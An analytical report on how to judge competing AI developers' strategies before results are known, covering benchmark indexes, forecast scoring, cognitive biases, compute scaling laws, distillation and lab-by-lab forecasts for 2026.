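# Judging competing AI development strategies before their results are known

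## What it means to judge an AI strategy before its results are known

The handful of companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems choose different technical methods, buy different amounts of computing power, hire different people and seek different customers. The results of these choices can take a year or more to appear. Investors, governments and researchers usually have to decide whom to fund, whom to regulate or where to work before then. An ex ante evaluation is a judgement of a developer's choices that is made, and given a date, before the results exist.

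In January 2026, OpenAI was the obvious answer to which company would have the best AI model at the end of the year. Its GPT-5.2 Pro, released the month before, scored 154.7 in results compiled later in the year by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 149.6. By late November OpenAI looked like a worse answer, though how much worse depended on the index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). On Epoch AI's index the same two models roughly tied for first, as Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026).

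OpenAI makes the GPT models and the chatbot ChatGPT. Anthropic, founded in 2021 by former OpenAI employees, makes the Claude models and earns most of its money from businesses. Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory and makes the Gemini models. Meta, which owns Facebook, makes the Muse models. xAI, now the AI division of Elon Musk's SpaceX, makes Grok. The best-known Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot (Kimi) and Z.ai (GLM). They let anyone download many of their models. A frontier lab is a developer whose best models are at or near the highest measured capability. In late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind fitted that description most clearly.

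### What the observer is judging

"Who will win?" can be about a technical approach, a company, a country or the pace of the whole field, and the answers can differ.

An approach is the technical part of what a developer does, such as training ever larger language models, or having a model learn how the physical world behaves by watching video. A strategy is the developer's whole set of bets, on compute, talent, funding and product focus as well as on the approach. An approach can succeed while the company that pioneered it gains only a short lead. In late 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first widely used model that works through a problem at length before it answers. Other labs soon copied this "reasoning" method, and progress across the field sped up, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Reasoning models remained a good bet for years, but OpenAI's own lead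 with o1 lasted only a little over three months by Epoch AI's measure.

At least recently, it has been easier to predict which country will lead in AI than which company. In Epoch AI's scores, the best Chinese model was about eight points behind the leader both at the start of January 2026, when it was DeepSeek-V3.2, and in mid-June, when it was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max. An observer could have been fairly confident that an American company would lead in December and still have had little idea which one. A trend line through past top scores gives an estimate of next year's best score, but not of who will hold it. This report is about approaches and companies, and it discusses countries and the overall pace of the field only where they bear on those.

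Most people who make these judgements are outside observers without access to a developer's internal experiments, unreleased models or full accounts. Three terms come up constantly in their writing. Training turns a very large mathematical function into a usable model by adjusting billions of numbers inside it, first so that it predicts text well and then so that it does well on practice tasks. Compute is the computing capacity that a developer uses for research, training and running finished models; outsiders can only estimate how much each lab has. Research automation is the use of AI systems to do AI research and engineering, such as writing code and running experiments. It matters for forecasts because a lab whose models are slightly better now may be able to improve them faster later.

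### What the two main indexes measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. An index combines a model's scores on several benchmarks into one number. Two indexes appear in most arguments about who leads, and they work differently.

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of test scores. The version that Artificial Analysis (2026) launched on October 27, 2026 has nine tests in four groups, each worth a quarter of the index: knowledge work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning. One coding test, for example, measures whether a model can make changes to real software projects that the projects' maintainers would accept. Tests with private questions or held-back answers make up 60% of the index, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers.

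The weights matter because no model is best at everything. At the launch, six models from five companies each led at least one of the nine tests. Claude Opus 5.5 came first overall with 58 points and GPT-6 Astra second with 57, but different weights could easily have reversed that order. In September, changes to the tests closed a larger gap without either model having to improve. GPT-6 Astra was five points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on September 3, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The firm then revised the index twice that month, replacing some tests and updating others, and the two models tied at 53, as the newsletter The Code recorded.

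The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) starts from a practical problem: old models and new ones have rarely taken the same tests. Epoch AI links 41 benchmarks through the models that have taken more than one of them, and gives more credit for doing well on the harder ones. The Epoch AI method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. Each model has a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D. In the standard form of such a method, the score to expect is

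expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the expected score climbs towards 100% as the gap grows. A computer then finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known results together. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the original version of the method.

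The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. When the index launched, a gain of five points corresponded to about a doubling in the length of task a model could finish half of the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a person.

Both the scores and the ranking are uncertain. Bogaart and colleagues put the chance that GPT-6 Astra was more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 at 72%, and the chance that it was more capable than Claude Fable 5.1 at 99%. Scores also change after release as new results come in. Lee gave GPT-6 Astra 166 points in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and by November the model had 169. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* raises a more basic objection. It compares the ECI to an IQ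 scale, where the size of a step comes from the statistician's assumptions rather than anything in the world, and adds that people design benchmarks partly in response to the models that exist at the time. The point about step size is stronger against claims about how far ahead a lab is than against claims about which lab is ahead. The point about benchmark design applies to both kinds of claim.

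### What counts as success

Success most often means the top score on a stated date, and in 2026 the choice of date could decide whether a forecast of the leader was right. Claude Opus 5.5 led the Artificial Analysis index on October 27. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place the next day, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). By November 17, Anthropic led again with Claude Fable 5.2, and Gemini 4 Carbon had dropped to third.

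Counting the share of the year that each lab spends in the lead removes some of this luck and gives a different winner. On the ECI, OpenAI's models had the highest score from New Year until June 9, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Even then the two labs were almost tied. ProPakistani, a news site, reported 161 points for Fable 5 and 160 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, while an Epoch AI table that runs to mid-June has GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 0.3. GPT-6 Astra later put OpenAI clearly in front, and by late October it shared first place with Claude Opus 5.5, as Mantell and Stewart (2026) noted in *The Epoch Brief*. OpenAI has led this index for more days in 2026 than any other lab, whoever holds first place on December 31. Some of its leads were very small, however. In February it was 0.3 points ahead of Anthropic, far inside the range of error.

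An observer might also care about one kind of work more than another. Lee found that GPT-6 Astra set a record on mathematics benchmarks but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167. A newer benchmark, GDPx, covers eleven fields where its makers expect AI to be most valuable, including chip design, biology and finance, and leaves out fields such as real estate. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came first on the benchmark in late November, despite being weak at software engineering.

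Investors may not care about benchmarks at all. In *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (2026), an opinion article in Fortune, Pejic writes that Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and OpenAI had $10 billion. Anthropic also received 55% of what businesses spent on direct access to language models, nearly double OpenAI's share, though ChatGPT was still ahead among consumers. Pejic thinks the race will be decided by who can keep raising money, and concludes that it is now between Anthropic and Google. This excludes the company with the second-best model on the Artificial Analysis index.

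Finally, success can mean being first to reach a stated capability. This definition avoids arguments about small differences in score, but there may be no winner for a long time. Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own daily work and graded the results by the standard it expects of employees. Hong reported in November that none met that standard, not even the two models at the top of the ECI. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leaders in an earlier round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%. It also gives some reasons why benchmark scores differ from performance on real work: benchmarks favor tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train their models to the test.

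A claim such as "Anthropic has the better strategy" cannot be shown right or wrong until someone adds a measure and a date. Below, "success" means the outcome specified in a judgement, together with the measure and date used to decide whether it happened.

### How to score a forecast

A forecast that others can check has a date and a probability. The usual way to grade it is the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability and what happened, where 1 stands for "it happened" and 0 for "it did not". Lower is better. Suppose the observer in January gave OpenAI a 70% chance of leading a named index on December 31:

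If OpenAI leads: (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09  
If it does not: (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49

Someone who knows nothing and says 50% scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens. Squaring the error makes confident mistakes count heavily, so a forecaster does best on average by stating the probability they believe.

One forecast reveals very little, because a 70% forecast should fail three times in ten. Many forecasts together can show whether a forecaster is well calibrated, meaning that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. But a well-calibrated forecaster can still have no insight into any particular lab. If the leading lab keeps its place in four of every ten quarters, a person who says "40%" every quarter without reading any papers is perfectly calibrated, with an average Brier score of 0.24.

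This is why a forecast needs a baseline to beat. The simplest here is "today's leader will still lead". Someone who always predicts this with full certainty scores 0 when it holds and 1 when it fails. In the imaginary case above, that averages 0.6, far worse than always saying 40%. A fair test of an expert is whether they beat the better of these two simple rules. Prediction markets, where people trade on such questions, can be even harder to beat.

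The naive baseline, which predicts that today's leader will still lead, works well for forecasts a week ahead but poorly for forecasts a year ahead. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year after its release in March 2023, and that no model since has led for nearly as long. Companies tend to hold the lead longer than models do, because a lab can replace its own leading model, as OpenAI did repeatedly in early 2026. Even so, it is fairly easy for an expert to beat the baseline on a one-year forecast.

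### Why judgements made afterwards mislead

Psychologists have found at least two problems with waiting for the results before judging whose strategy was good, although waiting would be easier.

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, once an outcome is known, that it was likely all along. In 1975 Baruch Fischhoff had people read about an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told some of them how it ended. He then asked how likely each possible ending would have seemed without that information. People who had been told an ending rated it as more likely than people who had not, so they failed to set aside what they had learned. The same bias can affect anyone who now remembers the success of large language models as obvious. The main protection is a dated, written forecast, because it records what someone expected before the outcome was known.

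Outcome bias affects how people rate the quality of a decision. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described medical decisions to students and asked how good the decisions were. In one case, a doctor performed a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. Students rated the decision higher when the patient lived than when the patient died, though the doctor had the same information in both versions. When asked directly, participants said that outcomes should not count. In other experiments, which used gambles for money, participants also rated a choice higher when the rejected option turned out badly. If the same bias applies to AI strategies, a lab's bet would look wiser when a rival's bet fails, even if the two bets are unrelated.

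Google's experience in 2026 shows how quickly a judgment based on results can change. By late September, Google had gone more than seven months without releasing a model above its cheaper Flash line, and its last such model scored 30 on an index where GPT-6 Astra scored 53, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). An observer judging by results in August would have rated Google's strategy poorly. Gemini 4 Argon then matched GPT-6 Astra, and four weeks later its successor led the revised index. Models of this size take months to prepare, so much of the strategy behind them must already have been in place in August.

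People who study what makes an AI lab succeed risk survivorship bias because they usually look at well-known labs. If all of these labs spent heavily on compute, we still can't conclude that heavy spending works without also looking at companies that spent heavily and fell behind. Those companies are harder to find because they merge, change business or stop publishing, and nobody keeps testing their models. An ex ante evaluation can avoid this bias if the observer lists all the candidates at the start and doesn't drop the ones that later disappear.

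## The view that compute and money identify the likely winners

One way to list the candidates at the start is to ask which developers can pay for enough compute. Outsiders can estimate this from data-center construction, chip sales and company accounts before a new model exists. People who favor this approach think compute has driven most of the progress in AI so far and expect the next leader to come from the few companies that have a lot of it.

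AI companies make the same argument. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition between the US and China, grants that talent, data and better algorithms matter, but adds that "each of those inputs is irrelevant if the compute is insufficient". Anthropic has an interest in this argument because it competes with Chinese labs and wants the US government to tighten its limits on their supply of advanced chips.

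### Where the idea comes from

In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit large amounts of computation win in the end. Researchers usually treat computing power as fixed during a project, so they try to improve a system by building in what people know about the problem. This helps at first, but then progress stalls. Meanwhile, computation gets cheaper, and a simpler method that can use more of it overtakes the specialized one. In 1997, a program that searched enormous numbers of positions beat the world chess champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Sutton describes the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

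Sutton's argument is about methods rather than companies. Cheaper computation eventually reaches everyone, so the argument alone gives no reason to bet on the richest lab. It does suggest asking in advance whether an approach will keep improving as compute grows. Survivorship bias is a risk here too, because the essay doesn't count the methods that used a lot of computation and still failed.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, put numbers on the relationship. They trained language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and measured each model's loss. Loss is a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. When a developer spends its compute in the best way, they found, loss follows a power law:

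L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

C is the training compute and C₀ is a constant fitted to the data. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, so the loss falls by about 11%. Halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute. These are poor returns, but the curve held across eight orders of magnitude of compute, and changes to a model's shape made little difference. A developer could estimate how much a bigger budget would lower the loss before spending it.

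The formula has no floor, although Kaplan and colleagues noted that loss must level off before it reaches zero. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, added one:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable, and the loss above E is called the reducible loss. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D FLOP (arithmetic operations). With the exponents that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted (0.34 and 0.28), ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by about 30%. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early, and the corrected values raise the cut to about 34%.

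Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind also showed that developers had been using compute inefficiently. Kaplan and colleagues had advised putting most of any extra compute into larger models, but Hoffmann's team found that model size and data should increase in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla (70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens) with about the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher (280 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens). Chinchilla did clearly better across a large range of tests. By the corrected formula, a well-balanced model could have reached Gopher's loss with about half the compute. One of the founding papers of the compute view is therefore also evidence that two labs with equal compute can get different results.

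Ten times Chinchilla's compute would lower its loss by less than 3%, because most of the remaining loss is a floor that more compute can't reduce. Test scores can change much more. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 language models released between 2022 and early 2025. In their results, ten times the compute would take a model from 50% to about 69% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, with scores adjusted for guessing.

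Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute. This is probably the best statistical support for the view, but it is mostly about change over time. The top model at the end of their period, GPT-4.5, used almost 5,000 times as much compute as the top model at the start, Llama 2 70B, so compute was bound to be the main factor. The result explains why the best models of 2025 were better than those of 2023, but it is much less useful for predicting which of two rivals with similar budgets will be ahead. The study also leaves out reasoning models and relies on outside estimates of closed models' compute, though the main result holds without those estimates.

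### Effective compute

Researchers combine hardware and methods in one quantity:

effective compute = physical compute × efficiency

Efficiency here means how many times less compute a developer needs than a reference method to reach the same capability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* illustrates this with two curves of capability against compute, in which the better method reaches the same capability with less compute. A lab with a tenth of its rival's compute needs ten times the rival's efficiency to match it. If it is only four times as efficient, it still falls short by a factor of 2.5.

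*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) models performance as p = f_a(f_h(i)), where i is the sum invested, f_h converts dollars into computing operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Chip prices determine the first conversion, and algorithms the second. In this model, if two labs pay the same prices and know the same methods, any difference in their performance comes from how much they spend.

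Estimates of past efficiency gains differ so much that it is hard to say how difficult a tenfold advantage would be to achieve. Epoch AI's best guess is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold each year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. The essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* credits improvements in learning algorithms, apart from the Transformer (the network design behind modern language models), with perhaps only a tenfold gain since 2018. The estimates differ partly because Epoch AI includes better training data, which it thinks may account for most of the progress. A lab that needs a tenfold advantage from algorithms alone may therefore have to outdo years of work by the whole field.

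The same figures can be used to convert a compute gap into a delay. Suppose two labs always have equally good methods, efficiency grows tenfold a year, and both labs' compute grows fourfold a year, the rate that Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates for OpenAI. Effective compute then grows fortyfold a year, and a lab with a tenth of the other's compute reaches each level of effective compute about seven months after the other. Across Epoch AI's range for efficiency growth, the delay is between five and thirteen months.

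### Can a lab with a tenth of the compute catch up?

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines three ways to close such a gap: inventing better methods faster, copying the leaders' methods, and training on the outputs of the leaders' models. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) combined. Each method narrows the gap only if it helps the poorer lab more than the richer one, because a tenfold gap stays tenfold if both labs become three times as efficient.

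A shortage of compute can encourage invention. It gives a lab good reason to look for savings, and the lab can try ideas that a rival would consider too risky for a far larger training run. DeepSeek has developed several widely admired methods this way. But testing ideas also takes compute, and AI labs use more of it on experiments than on anything else. Richer labs also pay more, with junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earning about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI or Google, but Epoch AI acknowledges that these discoveries may not have needed much compute, which weakens this last piece of evidence.

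Copying is often quick. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months, although it knew only the outline of the design. Its version scored about 80% on a standard measure, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. Labs that copied o1's reasoning method did so within months, some with several times less training compute. But a lab that understood a rival's method on the day of release might still need three months to train a model with it, and the rival would keep improving its own models during that time. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so copying has not removed their need for research compute. The leading labs also copy, especially from labs that publish their models.

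Distillation, which here means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, is the most promising of the three. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares two ways of training the same base model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. It scored 47.0% on AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, after training by trial and error alone. It scored 72.6% when trained instead on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek released in January 2025.

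DeepSeek distilled R1 into Qwen models of several sizes, and Epoch AI uses the results to show the limits of distillation. MATH contains competition math problems and GPQA graduate-level science questions. Active parameters are the parameters a model uses for each token.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
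| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model scores 86% as high as its teacher on MATH but only 36% as high on AIME. Someone who looked only at MATH would conclude that distillation had almost closed the gap. Every student in the table scores below its teacher on every test, which fits the idea that distillation is better for catching up than for overtaking.

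Epoch AI calls its evidence on distillation patchy. The apparent savings range from several-fold on GPQA to over a hundredfold on MATH, and the broader examples measure different things, such as training data in one case and model size in another. Developers may tune distilled models to particular benchmarks. Reasoning across many kinds of task probably still requires large-scale trial-and-error training, which a lab can't get from another model's outputs alone. The leaders can also keep their best models private or restrict who uses them. Anthropic, which has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude, thinks the US could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping distillation and closing loopholes in its chip controls.

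Epoch AI guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold gap by a factor of several but does not close it, and that the other two methods give the poorer lab little advantage. It concludes that labs with a tenth of the compute probably can't compete at the frontier, but does not rule it out, particularly if there is another breakthrough as large as reasoning models. This conclusion depends on the gap staying near tenfold. A lab with a third or a quarter of the compute might make up the difference.

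### The entry barrier

A stronger version of the view is that a company cannot compete at all without enough compute. *Musings on AI Companies of 2025-2026 (Jun 2025)*, a forum post, held that only Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta both had frontier training compute and were trying to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. It estimated that a frontier training system cost $5–7 billion in 2024 and $7–11 billion in 2025, and would cost $35–45 billion in 2026. The 2026 systems also needed new buildings, power and cooling that took about a year to put in place, so a company that had not started by mid-2025 would probably be too late for 2026, even if it had the money.

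In the comments, a reader asked about Safe Superintelligence, a neolab (a young, heavily funded AI research company) that had recently raised $2 billion. The reply was that even a major discovery might not be enough, because ideas leak or others rediscover them. The companies with compute could then use the neolab's idea to build a better model while the neolab was still building its data center.

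The list has mostly been accurate about which companies have the most compute. In May 2026 Epoch AI named the same five as probably having the most among AI developers, though it noted that it knew little about Microsoft's and Amazon's own efforts. The list was too long as a list of frontier labs, since neither xAI nor Meta clearly qualified by late 2026. The post also expressed the most confidence in Google and OpenAI for 2026 and doubt that Anthropic was building enough, yet Anthropic led the Artificial Analysis index in November.

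The post doesn't deserve much credit for naming the five companies. All of them were already prominent in June 2025, and an observer who knew nothing about chips could have listed them. The riskier prediction was that no other company would join them within a year and a half, and so far none clearly has.

Owning hardware has turned out to matter less than being able to pay to use it. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent Anthropic part of its Colossus 2 data center and all of Colossus 1, which has computing power equal to about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips, for up to $15 billion a year. A company on the list thus rented part of its advantage to a competitor. Epoch AI also estimates that the five companies together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Enough chips exist for a sixth competitor, but it would need the money to outbid their current users.

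### Who can compete, and who will be first

The more careful version of this view rules out some labs but does not rank the rest. A lab with a tenth of the leaders' compute is unlikely to hold the top score on a broad index, and if one did so for a few months, that would be strong evidence against the view. Among labs with enough compute, small differences in efficiency can decide the order. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI probably had less than twice Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025. A twofold advantage in efficiency, about what Chinchilla had over Gopher, would have made up for that difference.

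Critics of the view can point out that efficiency gains are uneven and arrive without warning. Mertens and colleagues found that some developers needed up to 61 times less compute than others for the same score. They also found a 41-fold difference in efficiency between a single developer's models at the 90th and 10th percentiles. An outsider can count a lab's chips a year ahead but usually learns about a better training method only when a model comes out, so a forecaster lacks the efficiency half of the formula for effective compute.

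DeepSeek-R1 matched the leading model, o1, on some tests within months of o1's release, and may have used only a tenth of the training compute. Epoch AI estimates that R1's training took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, against a very rough guess of 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports nearly equal scores on AIME, 79.8% for R1 and 79.2% for o1, though o1 led by about four points on GPQA. The paper also gives a training cost of $294,000, but this covers only the reasoning stage and not the base model.

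Defenders reply that efficiency gains tend to spread, and that the richest developers benefit from them too. Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of any improvement: more developers can afford a given level of performance, and every developer gets more performance for the same money. Followers can then do what only the leaders could do before, while the leaders use the same improvement to move further ahead. The exception is a task with a performance ceiling, such as reading handwritten digits. Programs have been over 99% accurate at this since the early 2000s, so a leader has almost nothing left to gain.

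Some improvements favor developers with more compute. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by the research group MIT FutureTech, reports that most of the efficiency gains of the past decade came from innovations that help more at larger scale. In one experiment, the advantage of a modern Transformer over an older kind of network grew from 6.3-fold to 26-fold as training compute rose thirtyfold. The group ran its experiments at no more than 10¹⁸ FLOP and extrapolated to 10²³, so the size of the effect in frontier models is very uncertain.

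The reply gives good reason to doubt that cheap methods will let a much poorer lab take the lead and keep it. It is less convincing for rivals with similar budgets, because a method that one lab keeps secret for six months could decide who is ahead during that time. The available data are not enough to tell how large such advantages are among the leading labs. Mertens and colleagues' estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were too imprecise to show that any of the three was more efficient than an ordinary small developer.

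## The view that talent, focus and research automation decide the order

If the richest labs can't be ranked by compute, observers have to compare them in other ways. Some analysts look at how the labs are run: who is leaving and joining, whether managers keep scarce chips for research or sell them, how determined the leaders are, and how much of the research the lab's own AI already does. Outsiders can learn a good deal of this from job announcements, press reports and company accounts, often months before a new model appears.

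FutureSearch and SemiAnalysis both made forecasts on these grounds in 2026. FutureSearch runs AI systems that research and forecast questions. According to the company, its chief executive, Dan Schwarz, built an internal prediction market at Google and was later chief technology officer of the forecasting site Metaculus. SemiAnalysis sells a newsletter and detailed estimates of chip production, data centers and AI companies' revenue. Confident forecasts about famous companies attract attention, which helps both businesses sell their products.

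### FutureSearch's scorecard

FutureSearch's *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026* forecasts which lab will lead at the end of the year. The page has no date but was probably written in January 2026. Its author writes that xAI had "just raised $20B", which xAI (2026) announced on January 6, and FutureSearch later called the forecast its "January argument".

The author ranked five companies on five factors, with 1 as the best rank:

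| Factor | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | xAI | Meta |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Model quality | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Data | 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Compute | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Talent | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Research automation | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Average rank | 2.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

Google ranked first in data because of Search, YouTube and Gmail, and first in compute because it designs its own AI chips (TPUs). Anthropic ranked last in both. It ranked first in talent because the author thought it had the most capable and motivated staff and lost the fewest people. In the author's view, OpenAI would have led in talent if so many people hadn't left, and Google had great researchers who might not be "hungry". On research automation, the author credited Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with making the company's engineers more productive. Google ranked low because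 of anecdotes that its engineers hardly used such tools, but outsiders can't easily check those anecdotes.

Google has the best average, but the author picked Anthropic, explaining that talent and research automation deserve more weight. How much more? Let w be the share of the total weight that goes to model quality, talent and research automation, split equally among the three, with the rest going to data and compute. The weighted ranks are then

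Anthropic: 1 × w + 5 × (1 − w) = 5 − 4w  
Google: (2 + 3 + 3)/3 × w + 1 × (1 − w) = 1 + 1.67w

A lower score is better. The two companies tie when w is 12/17, or about 71%, and Anthropic wins when w is higher. Five equal weights give w = 60%, so Google wins. If an observer raises only the weights on talent and research automation, as the author did, each has to count more than 1.75 times as much as each of the other factors for Anthropic to win. The table gives no basis for judging whether 1.75 is too much or too little, and the author gives no figure. Someone who accepts all 25 rankings could therefore still predict that Google will win, depending on the weights they choose.

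The author gives one reason for discounting data, which is that Anthropic had the best models despite having the least data. This argument uses the labs' current order to set the weights that predict their later order, so the prediction was likely to favor whichever lab the author already thought was ahead. The prediction still differed from the naive baseline on Epoch AI's index, where OpenAI led in January.

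Ranks also don't show how large the differences are. The author describes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as "effectively tied" on model quality, yet the table ranks them one, two and three. Giving all three a 2 would worsen Anthropic's average to 2.8, behind OpenAI's 2.6. Some ranks can also change within a year. Anthropic ranked last in compute in January, but by August it was buying compute from the two top-ranked companies, renting chips from xAI and contracting for up to a million of Google's TPUs. A lab with good models can attract the money to fix a shortage of chips, which supports the author's guess that compute would not slow Anthropic much.

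With less than a month to go, the January forecast's pick looks good. FutureSearch's *Google in the Post-Jeff Dean, Post-Demis Hassabis Era* (2026), a page that its author has kept updating, reports that after November 18 Anthropic led the Artificial Analysis index by three points, with OpenAI and Google tied for second. Anthropic and OpenAI are roughly level on Epoch AI's index. The forecast was about the quality of a company's AI systems "broadly construed" and named neither index. It also gave no probability, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for it.

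### Google falls behind

*Gemini Takes the Lead* reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro topped the Artificial Analysis index when it came out in early 2026, four points ahead of the next model. Google released no more flagship models after that.

Nolan (2026) reports in the Fortune article *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that Google presented Gemini 3.5 Pro in May, promised it for June, and missed both that deadline and another in mid-July. Three DeepMind engineers blamed the delays on a failure to prioritize coding. One of them traced the mistake to the summer of 2025, when Google was concentrating on protecting its search business and beating OpenAI at chat. By August, Google's strongest released model was Gemini 3.6 Flash. Micah Hill-Smith, who runs Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that it was behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta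 and one or two Chinese labs. In early September Google still had no new flagship, though it had shipped four of the smaller Flash models in 106 days (Shao, 2026, *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*).

Google was also losing senior researchers. In one week in June, Noam Shazeer, one of the leaders of Gemini, went to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who had shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, went to Anthropic. Kahn (2026), also in Fortune, wrote that such defections had raised doubts about Google's ability to stay at the forefront. On August 5, Demis Hassabis moved from chief executive of DeepMind to chairman, and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over its daily management. Jeff Dean, Google's longtime chief scientist, left the same day with Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals to found a neolab called Discovery Loop. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about 5% of its market value.

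### SemiAnalysis's calls on Meta and Google

A month before the reshuffle, SemiAnalysis had started to rate Meta's prospects above Google's. On July 9, Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues (2026) argued in *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* that a frontier model needs data, talent and compute, and that Meta was the only large cloud company or neolab on course to have all three. Meta had hired researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at very high salaries, and was building five data-center sites of at least a gigawatt each. The argument about data was the most original. Labs now train models on whole tasks, such as fixing a fault in a program, and score the results automatically. Good tasks are hard to write, so Meta had about 3,000 engineers writing them full-time and was recording its employees' screens to learn how they do office work.

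Kan and colleagues thought it "very possible" that Meta would be better than Google in six months, or by early January 2027. They said they would change their minds if Meta made a long-term sale of compute that it could not take back, disbanded its task-writing team, or lost its top researchers. This makes the forecast easier to check than most, although "very possible" could mean 30% or 70%. In a private note to paying clients the same day, the firm made a stronger forecast that both Meta and xAI were "likely" to pass Google by the end of the year.

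On August 7, two days after Dean's departure, the firm published part of that note in *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* (Kan, Brookhart and colleagues, 2026; GCP is Google's cloud business). The article also declared that DeepMind was no longer a frontier lab and, without giving a deadline, that its "odds of reaching SOTA [state of the art] again have dropped to zero."

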